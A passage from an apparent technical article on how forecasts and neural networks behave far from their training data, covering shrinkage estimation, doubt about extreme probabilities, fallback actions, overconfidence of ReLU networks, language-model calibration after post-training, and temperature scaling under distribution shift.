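| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 41.4 | 11.0 | 0.92 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1.80 | 14.0 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Mean 9, standard deviation 6 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Mean 4.5, standard deviation 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Only the last two forecasts avoid a large loss in every column. The third row is the best constant forecast for the training data, which Kang and colleagues call the optimal constant solution and describe as maximally cautious. For Gaussian forecasts, it uses the mean and standard deviation of all the training outcomes, and that standard deviation is usually much larger than the one at any single input. But if the line continues to x = 6, the outcome lies five of these larger standard deviations from the mean, and the forecast's log-loss is 14 nats.

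The training loss also determines whether a fallback can express uncertainty. A network trained on squared error outputs only a mean, so its best constant prediction is the average training outcome, with no measure of spread. Kang and colleagues point out that if such a network reverts to this constant, its predicted mean changes but its output doesn't indicate any uncertainty.

### Shrinking toward an arbitrary point

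A forecaster can gain by choosing a target even without a good reason to prefer any particular one. Stein showed in 1956 that using the observed values to estimate three or more unknown means is not the best available method. *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction* (George, Liang and Xu, 2012) reviews this result and its later counterpart for probability forecasts under log-loss. *Improved Minimax Predictive Densities Under Kullback–Leibler Loss* (George, Liang and Xu, 2006) had given a general proof of that counterpart.

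A forecaster observes p unknown means, written μ, once each with independent normal errors of variance v_x, and must forecast a second set of observations with error variance v_y. The score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the forecast, averaged over possible values of the first observations, x. It gives the same ranking of forecasts as expected log-loss.

With five means, v_x = 1 and v_y = 0.2, a forecast centred on the observed values with variance v_y has an average divergence of p·v_x/(2v_y), or 12.5 nats. Widening the variance to v_x + v_y accounts for the error in the observed values and reduces the divergence to (p/2) ln(1 + v_x/v_y), or 4.48 nats, whatever the true means are. Most of the gain therefore comes from widening the variance, before any shrinkage.

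The next improvement comes from averaging over a prior with density proportional to 1/‖μ‖^(p−2), where ‖μ‖ is the distance of μ from zero. Komaki proved in 2001 that the resulting forecast beats the widened one for every μ when p is at least 3. If the true means are all zero, the divergence drops by a further ((p − 2)/2) ln(1 + v_x/v_y), from 4.48 to 1.79 nats. This reduction approaches zero as the means move away from zero.

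George and colleagues explain this through m(z; v), the density that a prior gives to an observation z with error variance v. The saving over the widened forecast is

E[ln m(W; v_w)] − E[ln m(X; v_x)]

Here W is the average of the old and new observations, weighted by their precision, and its variance v_w is smaller than v_x. The saving is therefore positive if the expected value of ln m falls as the variance v grows. They show that its rate of change with v is

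E[∇²m/m − ½‖∇ ln m‖²]

where ∇²m is the sum of the second derivatives of m. The squared term can only lower this rate. The other term cannot raise it if ∇²m is never positive, a property called superharmonicity, and m has this property whenever the prior density does. In one or two dimensions, the only positive functions with this property everywhere are constants, so this way of improving the forecast needs at least three.

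The forecaster can shrink toward any point, because the proof holds wherever the prior is centred. The target can also be a line or plane, such as the set of points where all the means are equal. Shrinking toward that set resembles shrinking each forecast toward a common base rate. If the prior mixes several centres, the observations determine which one has the most influence. The forecaster gains on average with any of these targets, but the gain is substantial only when the true means are near the target.

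The guarantee requires normal errors with known variances and future observations with the same means as the past ones. It covers only the score summed over all dimensions, so the forecast for any single mean may get worse. *Predictive density estimation for multiple regression* extends the approach to regression, and *Bayesian inference and prediction for mean-mixtures of normal distributions* (2022) extends it to certain mixtures of normal distributions.

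These results support shrinking in general, but not shrinking more at inputs far from the training data, because they assume a correct model and involve no unfamiliar inputs. The amount of shrinking even falls as the observations get farther from the target. The closely related James–Stein estimate of the means, which assumes v_x = 1, multiplies the observed values by 1 − (p − 2)/‖x‖². With five means, this factor is 0.25 at a distance of 2 from the target and 0.92 at a distance of 6.

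### Doubt about the forecaster's own argument

People also extrapolate when they trust a chain of reasoning to give a very extreme probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, study calculations of catastrophic risk, such as the risk that a particle collider destroys the Earth. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion, they argue, has given the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

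P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

"Probing the Improbable" gives an example in which an argument puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. The paper describes a one in a thousand chance of a flaw as optimistic. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

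In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Alexander (2010) applies the same idea to an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Because bugs and modelling mistakes are far more common than one in a billion, Alexander moves the forecast back toward a prior of 50%, but notes that incumbents in Congress win about 90% of the time.

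Suppose the forecaster is 99% sure that the election model can be trusted. A fallback of 50% gives a forecast of 99.5%, and a fallback of 90% gives 99.9%. If the incumbent loses, the log-loss is 5.3 or 6.9 nats respectively, compared with 20.7 for the model's own forecast. Even a small allowance for error therefore removes most of the possible loss, and the choice between the two fallbacks matters much less.

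Ord and colleagues accept that a flawed model could be too low as easily as too high when its estimate is ordinary, but not when it is extreme. If P(X | A) is close to zero, almost any value of P(X | not A) is higher, so doubt about the model raises the forecast, and for the same reason doubt lowers a forecast close to one. A reader of Alexander's post made a similar point about the limited room above the model's figure, and another replied that log-odds have unlimited room in both directions. The probability scale is the relevant one for log-loss, as it was for averaging over models.

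Alexander contrasts the election with a fair lottery that has a billion players. Even if the forecaster has misunderstood how the lottery works, Bob is no more likely to win than anyone else, so his probability stays at one in a billion. This forecast is extreme, but it is already the neutral value. Moving every player's probability toward one half would imply hundreds of millions of winners.

Other readers disagreed about which value a forecast should move toward when there is doubt. One proposed treating the log-odds as uncertain and averaging the resulting probabilities, which should generally move the forecast toward one half. Another objected that doubt about the evidence should move it toward the prior, and saw no reason to move the prior itself to one half. A small example shows how both can be right.

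With a prior of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, evidence that appears to double the odds gives a forecast of 0.333. If the evidence is equally likely to be worthless or exactly as strong as it appears, the average of 0.2 and 0.333 is 0.267, which is closer to the prior. If it is equally likely to be worthless or to quadruple the odds, the average of 0.2 and 0.5 is 0.35, which is farther from the prior than 0.333 and closer to one half.

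If the only doubt is whether the argument counts at all, the averaged forecast lies between the argument's figure and the prior. If the doubt is symmetric around some value on the log-odds scale, the averaged forecast lies between one half and the probability at that value, wherever the prior is. If the doubt is asymmetric, the averaged forecast can move toward any probability. For example, if the log-odds rise by (1 − p)t with probability p and fall by pt otherwise, their mean stays the same, but the averaged forecast approaches p as t grows.

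Bugs, misread data and invalid reasoning are mostly reasons to give an argument no weight, so they favour returning to the prior. Symmetric doubt fits a forecaster who trusts the argument's direction and typical strength but not its precision. The forecaster has to average in both cases, but the mathematics doesn't determine the neutral value, which is P(X | not A), the probability of X if the argument is unsound.

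The probability assigned to a flaw in an argument should also depend on the argument's output. Suppose 1% of election models have serious bugs, and 10% of buggy models but only 0.1% of sound ones give billion-to-one odds in the incumbent's favor. After seeing such a forecast, the probability of a bug is about half. If the incumbent's chance is set at 50% when the model is buggy, the overall chance is about 75%, compared with 99.5% if the probability of a bug is left at 1%.

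*Advancing Certainty*, another LessWrong post, argues against this kind of discount. It says that a probability measures the strength of the evidence, not a feeling of confidence, and suggests imagining a computer that applies the forecaster's prior to the data from thousands of cases. This is a fair warning against adding doubt merely because a probability looks extreme, but any mistake in the prior would carry over to the computer's answers.

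### Fallback actions

When a system acts on its forecasts, the relevant neutral value is the action it takes when the input is uninformative. Kang and colleagues tested this with the rewards described earlier, +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, always choosing the same class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. The best constant prediction for a network trained to predict rewards is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. If the network's predictions drift toward those values on unfamiliar images, it abstains.

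They compared this network with an ordinary classifier trained on log-loss, which chose its most probable label. The classifier's best constant prediction is the frequency of each label in training. Abstaining is never the correct label, so the classifier does not abstain as its predictions approach that constant. Across CIFAR-10 and three other image collections, the two systems earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward predictor abstained more often and its lead over the classifier grew.

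The experiment changed the decision rule as well as the training target. If a classifier gives each of ten labels a probability of 0.1, that is enough to justify abstaining, because answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only above 0.8. Kang and colleagues tested a system that applied this threshold to a classifier whose temperature they had fitted on the unfamiliar images. The reward predictor performed fairly close to that system without being fitted on those images. Kang and colleagues don't claim that reward prediction is the best way to decide when to abstain.

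The same rewards would give a different fallback for the rare disease. Always answering "healthy" earns 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−4), or 0.95 on average, which is better than the 0 for abstaining. A reward predictor that reverted to its training average would therefore label every unfamiliar patient healthy. To make it abstain and refer those patients to a doctor instead, the designer would have to raise the penalty for a missed illness from 4 to more than 99, if a correct answer still earned +1.

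## What neural networks do by default far from their training data

The reward predictor abstained on unfamiliar images because its predictions drifted toward their training average, although it wasn't trained to do this. If ordinary training often produces this drift, networks already hedge to some extent without averaging over models or preparing for a worst case. Two findings seem to conflict on whether it does. A theorem from 2018 implies that a network's confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. In experiments from 2023, however, predictions usually moved toward the optimal constant solution as inputs became less familiar.

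### Confidence along a ray

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) study ReLU networks with fully connected, convolutional or residual layers.

The proof uses a ray, meaning all the inputs αx for a fixed x and a growing α. Each region in which the network is linear is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and a ray that leaves it can't enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one of them.

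In that last region, the score of class k is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k holds the slopes for that class, ⟨v_k, x⟩ is the sum of the products of slopes and inputs, and a_k is a constant. Let m be the class with the largest ⟨v_k, x⟩. The softmax gives it a probability of

1 / (1 + Σ exp(α⟨v_k − v_m, x⟩ + a_k − a_m))

where the sum runs over the other classes. Each ⟨v_k − v_m, x⟩ is negative, so every exponential shrinks to zero as α grows, and the probability of class m approaches 1.

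The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes in any region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine identical slopes in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. Even when the slopes differ, two classes can tie for the largest ⟨v_k, x⟩, but only in a negligible set of directions, so the result holds for almost every x.

This argument doesn't depend on the true labels, so class m may be wrong. If it is, the log-loss grows roughly in proportion to α. Dividing the scores by a fixed temperature only shifts the problem to larger α.

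Hein and colleagues prove that a different architecture, the radial basis function network, returns to equal probabilities far from all its training examples. This network adds up bell-shaped bumps centred on those examples. With two classes, bumps of width 1 and coefficients that differ between the classes by a total of 9, every forecast more than 3.5 units from the nearest training example is within 0.01 of one half. The network behaves much like the Gaussian process with a local kernel, and it also discards a true linear pattern far from the data.

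Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, review a related theorem by Xu and colleagues, which shows that a ReLU network trained by gradient descent approaches a linear function along any direction from the origin. The network can therefore continue a linear pattern correctly if the training data were diverse enough, but it can't follow most curved patterns. If the true log-odds are 1.5x, as in the running example, the network's growing confidence is justified.

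Many newer networks use smooth units such as the GELU, which is nearly linear for large positive inputs and nearly zero for large negative ones. Rocha and colleagues measured a GELU network whose output diverged on both sides of the data, although the unit's shape suggests that the output should flatten on one side.

### Return to the optimal constant solution

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions of the same tasks. The shifts included:

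- CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial corruptions
- artistic renditions and sketches of objects that the network had seen as photographs
- household objects in clip art and paintings, after training on product photographs
- new subclasses of familiar animal and object classes
- skin images from patients in other countries
- blurred faces
- Amazon reviews by new users

In the experiments, classifiers minimised log-loss, reward predictors minimised squared error, and networks that predicted numerical outcomes such as age minimised the log-loss of a Gaussian forecast. Each loss has its own optimal constant solution, which is the best single prediction to make for every input. For classifiers trained with log-loss, it is the class frequencies in the training data.

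Kang and colleagues scored how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to tell its inputs from training inputs. The score is the average probability the classifier assigns to test inputs having come from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly.

For the two kinds of probability forecast, they measured distance from the optimal constant solution by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the network's forecast to the constant one. With K equally common classes, this is ln K minus the entropy of the forecast. With two such classes, the distance is 0.637 nats for a forecast of 0.99, 0.193 for 0.80, and zero for 0.50. For reward predictors, they used the squared difference.

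Across all three losses, the distance tended to shrink as the unfamiliarity score rose, both for image networks of several designs and for DistilBERT, a small language network. The distance was computed for each input before averaging, which matters because an average forecast can look uniform even when each forecast is confident in a different class.

The predicted variance of the Gaussian forecasts rose with the shift, as the optimal constant solution requires. Smaller outputs would not by themselves produce a larger variance, so this result is evidence against the simpler explanation that unfamiliar inputs merely produce smaller outputs. That explanation could account for the classifiers' behavior, since scores of zero give equal probabilities.

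A shorter distance to the constant doesn't necessarily mean a lower log-loss. When classes are equally common, the distance depends on how confident the forecasts are, not on how often they are right. A network whose average confidence falls from 95% to 80% has moved toward the constant, but if its accuracy has fallen to 40%, it is more overconfident than before.

The measurements have other limits. For the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only test reviews that the network misclassified, to strengthen the shift. Classifiers are often less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar inputs, so this selection may account for part of the drift. The unfamiliarity score can also be high for familiar images. If a test set consists of one common type of training image, the simple classifier can easily recognise the set, although the network has seen many such images. The distances of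 two test sets are comparable only if the sets have roughly the same mix of labels.

Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. They altered MNIST digits with a standard adversarial attack, which changes pixels in the direction that most increases the loss. The network's predictions for these digits were farther from the constant than its predictions for unaltered digits.

The other exception involved networks that predicted age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved the predictions toward the constant, but impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, moved them away from it, and the predicted ages rose as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suggest that the networks may have learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise resembled strong evidence of older age.

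### Features that miss the weights

Each layer of a network multiplies its incoming features, φ, by a weight matrix, W, adds a vector of constants called biases, b, and applies its nonlinear units to the result, Wφ + b. Kang and colleagues explain the drift by what happens to Wφ and b.

Training aligns a layer's weights W with the features φ of training inputs, so that both lie in largely the same few directions. The features of an unfamiliar input have a smaller share of their length in the directions that W amplifies, so Wφ is smaller. The next layer receives a weaker signal that again aligns poorly with its weights, so the signal keeps shrinking from layer to layer. The biases do not depend on the input, so near the end of the network they determine most of the output.

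Suppose the last layer of a small classifier receives two features, with weights of 3 and 0, and has a bias of −1.10, which corresponds to a base rate of 25%.

| Features | Length of feature vector | Wφ | Log-odds | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 2.06 | 6 | 4.90 | 0.993 |
| (0.3, 2) | 2.02 | 0.9 | −0.20 | 0.450 |
| (0, 2) | 2.00 | 0 | −1.10 | 0.250 |

The three feature vectors have nearly the same length, but the weights use only the component in the first direction. When that component is zero, the forecast equals the base rate.

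Kang and colleagues checked each part of this account in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the average size of Wφ in the later layers fell relative to its size for training images. The share of the features' length that lay in the strongest directions of W fell too. When they set the signal entering a late layer to zero, so that only the biases passed forward, the output was close to the optimal constant solution. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern.

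Their theory covers a narrower setting. It assumes a deep ReLU network without biases, two classes, inputs of limited length, and an exponential loss instead of log-loss. It also assumes that training uses infinitely small steps and that the network fits every training example with some margin. If such a network is deep and wide enough, training produces weight matrices that each respond almost entirely to one direction. The final output is then small if the features at any layer have almost no component in that layer's direction.

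Kang and colleagues hypothesize that unfamiliar inputs produce such features, reasoning that training never adjusts the weights to these inputs. The theorem doesn't prove this hypothesis.

They add a single bias to the last layer to study the constant. They prove that its value is proportional to the sum of the labels, coded as −1 and +1, of the examples closest to the decision boundary. This bias approximates the optimal constant solution only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set. That condition could fail for a disease that affects 1% of patients, because the examples near the boundary might be half healthy and half ill. The network would then fall back on a probability closer to 50% than to 1%.

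### Longer inputs and different inputs

The theorem of Hein and colleagues and the experiments of Kang and colleagues concern different changes to the input. Without biases, a ReLU network's output is exactly proportional to the length of its input:

f(αx) = αf(x)

The output is therefore the input's length multiplied by a value that depends only on the input's direction. Hein and colleagues fix the direction and let the length grow, but corrupting or replacing an image of bounded length mainly changes its direction.

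Suppose a bias-free network gives log-odds of 5 to a training input of length 1, and log-odds of 0.2, a forecast of 0.55, to an unfamiliar input of the same length. Making the unfamiliar input ten times longer raises its log-odds to 2 and the forecast to 0.88. At 45 times the length, the log-odds are 9 and the forecast is 0.99988. This network is consistent with both findings. In a network with biases, the biases can dominate when the signal is weak, but they become negligible as the input grows.

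The measurements by Hein and colleagues fit this account. The table gives the average probability that ordinary networks assigned to their most probable class. Equal probabilities across all classes would give 10% for the first three networks and 1% for the last.

| Trained on | Its own test images | Other image collections | Noise | Noise adjusted to raise confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 49.2–82.1% | 46.3% | 100% |
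| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0% | 72.2–73.2% | 72.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 73.8–80.0% | 82.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 53.1–59.2% | 61.4% | 100% |

Every network was less confident on unfamiliar images than on its own test images, which is consistent with the later experiments, but none came close to the neutral value of equal probabilities. For the CIFAR-10 network, random noise lowered confidence less than most of the other image collections did.

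For the last column, Hein and colleagues searched for small changes to the noise images that raised the network's confidence, much as an adversarial attack does. They found images that still looked like noise but received nearly certain forecasts. A network's behaviour on random unfamiliar inputs is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on inputs that someone has selected.

They also measured how much they had to multiply random noise images before each network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for the MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. A network can thus become highly confident well before an input is extremely large. Most of the multiplied images are no longer valid, because they have pixel values above the allowed maximum.

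The problem persists, however, when pixel values are limited. Hein and colleagues clipped the pixel values to the allowed range, and between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still received a confidence above 95%. At the median factor for CIFAR-10, clipping leaves about 88% of a noise image's pixel values at their maximum. The clipped image is as unfamiliar as the original noise, but the network assigns it much higher confidence. Bounded inputs allow predictions to return to a constant, but whether they do depends on the directions of the new inputs.

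Hein and colleagues also added a hedge deliberately by training networks to give equal probabilities on noise. Even their strongest version reached 99.9% confidence when they multiplied the noise by a large enough factor.

### A single layer normalization

Layer normalization subtracts the average of a layer's values from each value and divides by their standard deviation. The values 1, 2 and 6 become −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39, and so do 10, 20 and 60. This removes the signal's overall size, the quantity that drives confidence up in the theorem.

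Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, analyse infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error. They prove that for a common class of networks without layer normalization, including fully connected ReLU networks, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. Including one layer normalization anywhere in the network keeps the output bounded across all inputs, whatever the training set.

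Their proof treats the trained network as a Gaussian process. The kernel, which measures how strongly one input's output depends on another's, grows without limit in the ordinary network. Layer normalization puts a ceiling C on it. If the training set has n examples with outcomes y, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of kernel values between them, the bound is

|average output| ≤ n √(C · max|y| / λ)

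The bound applies to an average over random starting weights, so an individual network can exceed it. The bound may also be very large. With 10,000 examples and every other quantity equal to 1, it is 10,000, which would allow nearly certain forecasts if the output were log-odds.

The result also depends on the training process. Ziomek and colleagues show that some networks with layer normalization fit the training data as well as possible and still have unbounded outputs. Gradient descent from the usual random starting weights avoids these solutions, at least on average for infinitely wide networks.

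Ziomek and colleagues fitted networks of ordinary width to a line, a parabola and a sine wave. Outside the training data, networks without layer normalization continued the trend at its edge, while those with it soon levelled off. In a more practical test, the team predicted a measure of protein structure for proteins larger than any in the training set. Networks with layer normalization explained about 50% of the variation, compared with 31% for the network without it. On proteins of sizes seen in training, all the networks explained about 60%.

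A forecast can level off far from a neutral value. If the log-odds in the running example levelled off at 4.5, their value at x = 3, the forecast would be 0.989 at every larger x. With a hit rate of 80%, that forecast would still have a higher log-loss than a forecast of one half. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded forecast can be wrong, and that continuing a linear trend is sometimes the right choice.

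The return to a constant does not require layer normalization either. Kang and colleagues found similar patterns in networks with layer normalization, with batch normalization (which rescales values using averages over many examples), and with neither. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that the number of input variables matters. In their analysis of ReLU networks with very many input variables, the kernel is nearly constant for inputs of moderate length, so it hardly distinguishes between them.

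### A language model's fallback

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so a user can't multiply a question by 100. Most of these models also use layer normalization or something similar. A question is far from the training data when it concerns something the model has rarely or never encountered, such as a little-known person.

Developers first pretrain a language model to minimise log-loss on the next token over a vast collection of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. The model therefore has two sets of training data, and its predictions on unfamiliar inputs could move toward the average of either.

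Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that the fallback comes from a particular part of the fine-tuning data. For familiar questions, a pretrained model already has useful associations, and fine-tuning can build on them. For unfamiliar questions, it has little to build on, but it can still lower its loss by learning the best blind guess:

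P_unf = the distribution over answers with the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples

This is an optimal constant solution computed from those examples alone. On an unfamiliar test question, the model should then repeat the blind guess.

They tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by the pretrained model's log-loss on the correct answer. In one version of the data, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, equally often. As the test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first version moved toward equal probabilities for all four answers, while the model trained on the second moved toward an even split between B and C.

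The second fallback is a hedge toward a neutral value that suits only the model's fine-tuning data, so it would raise log-loss on questions with evenly spread answers. On such questions, a forecast of 0.48 for B and for C and 0.02 for each of the others has an expected log-loss of 2.32 nats, compared with 1.39 for equal probabilities.

A further experiment used trivia questions with short written answers. Labelling the unfamiliar fine-tuning questions "I don't know" made the model give this response more often as test questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were attached to randomly chosen questions, the model still gave the response, but no more often for unfamiliar questions than for familiar ones. The unfamiliarity scores depend on the pretrained model's errors, so a question also scores as unfamiliar if the model has learned a false answer to it.

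In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on invented biographies, so they knew exactly which people were unfamiliar to each model. Each person had a randomly chosen birthplace, university, employer and so on. Early in training, the models learned how common each value was, and their forecasts became as good as possible without information about individuals. Their performance stayed at that level for a while before they began to learn facts about particular people.

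As soon as they did, the models also became overconfident about people they had never encountered. The facts were invented at random, so a new name carried no information about them, and the overall frequencies remained the best forecast. Because log-loss is a proper scoring rule, any departure from those frequencies raises the expected loss. The models had learned this neutral forecast, but further training on the same log-loss led them away from it on unfamiliar names.

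### Unfamiliar questions and difficult questions

A model can give a false answer even when its forecast is not overconfident. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) constructs a calibrated model that remembers every fact in its training data. On other questions, it abstains at the correct rate and otherwise picks a possible answer at random. If asked for the birthday of someone absent from that data, such a model would spread its probability evenly over all 365 dates, which is the neutral forecast. When it named a date, it would still be wrong 364 times out of 365.

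Language models nonetheless fabricate more often on rare topics. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes this as a well-established finding and tests models on concepts that do not exist, which no training data can have covered. The models behaved much as they did on rare but real concepts. This supports using invented concepts to test how models handle unfamiliar topics, but measuring log-loss would also require the models' probabilities.

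Most recent studies of stated confidence vary the difficulty of questions instead. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88%, and 79% of their answers were right. They were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones.

In one task, the models were given a person's sex and current age, guessed the age at which the person would die, and stated the probability that their guess was within a certain number of years. Michael and colleagues calculated the true probabilities from American life tables. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability averaged 9.6%.

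The word "overconfident" can be misleading here, because a forecast of 34.2% is already closer to one half than the correct 9.6% is, and shrinking it further toward one half would increase the expected log-loss. If we treat the averages as a single forecast, the expected loss is 0.48 nats at 34.2%, 0.32 at 9.6% and 0.69 at one half. The models' confidence fell on the harder questions, but not far enough.

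Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. On the life-expectancy task, they averaged 53.5% confidence and scored 54.2%, while the six other models averaged 66.5% confidence and scored 52.8%. The reasoning models' overconfidence also grew much more slowly as questions became harder. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), which uses Brazilian university entrance exams, found that models reported more uncertainty on questions they considered harder, and that their accuracy fell as that uncertainty rose.

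These results are evidence that some language models can lower their confidence when a question is visibly hard. But a question can be hard to answer and still be familiar, such as one about a coin toss or life expectancy. A question about an obscure person may look as easy as one about a famous person, so a model that recognises difficulty may still fail to recognise unfamiliarity.

### Confidence after post-training

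Post-training, the stages after pretraining, includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six models on MMLU before and after post-training. They also tested the post-trained models with and without the chat template, the format that marks whether text comes from the user or the model.

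The table gives the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting forecasts into ten groups by confidence.

| Model | Pretrained only | Post-trained | Post-trained, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
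| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training increased the error in every model, and the chat template increased it further. Accuracy improved, but the Brier score got worse for all six. Log-loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does, so it may have worsened more. The comparison does not separate familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, and the extra confidence could be spread over both.

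Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed the post-trained models identical answers, labelled either as the model's own or as the user's. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was labelled as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for the model's confidence. The label doesn't affect whether the answer is correct, so this difference in confidence cannot reflect how much the model knows about the question.

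*BaseCal* (2026) found the same effect of post-training in three model families on questions with free-form answers. In one of them, Olmo 2, every post-training method it examined made calibration worse. A plausible reason for the pretrained models' advantage is that log-loss rewards accurate probabilities, while later stages of training often reward something else. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the models that score responses during reinforcement learning often gave higher scores to confident answers, whether or not these were correct. But good calibration can sometimes survive. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that, for certain settings and types of question, language models' confidence in the meaning of their answers matched their accuracy "surprisingly often".

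Post-training can also teach a model to be cautious on unfamiliar questions if it rewards caution. Kang and colleagues added a fifth option, abstaining, to MMLU questions and fine-tuned Llama 2 on them by reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among the four answers lost 1.75 points on average. As questions became less familiar, the model guessed more randomly if abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained more often if abstaining scored 0.

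## Methods that add the hedge, and how much log-loss they save

Ordinary training does not reliably produce a hedge on unfamiliar inputs, so researchers have designed methods to add one. Some methods rescale a trained network's predictions. Others change the output layer, the training data or the loss, or average the predictions of several networks.

Papers on these methods often report how well a network's confidence separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but good separation does not imply good probabilities. A two-label classifier that gives its favoured label 0.999 on every familiar input and 0.99 on every unfamiliar one separates the two groups perfectly. If it is right on only 60% of the unfamiliar inputs, its log-loss there is 1.85 nats, far worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each label a probability of 0.5. To find out whether a hedge helps, we need to measure log-loss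 on shifted inputs that still have a correct label.

### Temperature scaling under shift

Temperature scaling is the cheapest method, because it needs only one number fitted on held-out familiar examples.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how this works under shift and compared it with ensembles of ten separately trained networks and with dropout, which switches off random units and averages the forecasts over many draws. They applied 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths to images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They also used Criteo, a dataset of 37 million online adverts on which a network predicts whether the user will click, and simulated shift by replacing the categories that describe an advert with random ones at varying rates.

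The table gives the median log-loss across the shifted versions of each dataset. The last column gives the loss from a neutral forecast, which uses equal probabilities for every class in the photograph datasets and the base rate of about 25% for the adverts.

| Shifted data | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble of ten | Neutral forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.120 | 0.871 | 0.771 | 0.653 | 2.303 |
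| ImageNet | 2.912 | 2.837 | 3.046 | 2.446 | 6.908 |
| Criteo | 0.788 | 0.829 | 0.577 | 0.552 | 0.56 |

In tests on photographs, a temperature fitted on familiar data still saved 0.25 nats on CIFAR-10 and 0.08 on ImageNet, while an ensemble saved 0.47 on both. Calibration was good on familiar images but worsened as corruption grew stronger.

For a quarter of the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, the plain network's log-loss was at least 2.36 nats, slightly worse than assigning equal probabilities to the ten classes. The upper quartile was 1.69 with temperature scaling and 1.54 for the ensemble. (The paper's table appears to swap the labels of the upper and lower quartiles.) Even a single temperature can therefore prevent much of the excess log-loss when a network is overconfident on both familiar and corrupted images.

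On the shifted adverts, temperature scaling made the log-loss worse, raising it from 0.788 to 0.829. The method multiplies the log-odds by a constant c, and log-loss is convex in c. The loss is 0.693 at c = 0 and 0.788 at c = 1, so it is at most 0.788 for any c in between. If the medians refer to the same level of shift, the fitted c must have been above 1. Fitting c to the familiar adverts apparently made the forecasts more extreme, which was the wrong correction for the shifted ones.

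On unshifted adverts, the plain network's log-loss was about 0.5, only slightly better than predicting the 25% base rate for every advert. The ensemble was about level with the base rate at the median shift and worse at the upper quartile, where its loss was 0.608. Comparing only the networks would not have shown this, because the ensemble beat the plain network throughout.

### SNGP's distance-aware output layer

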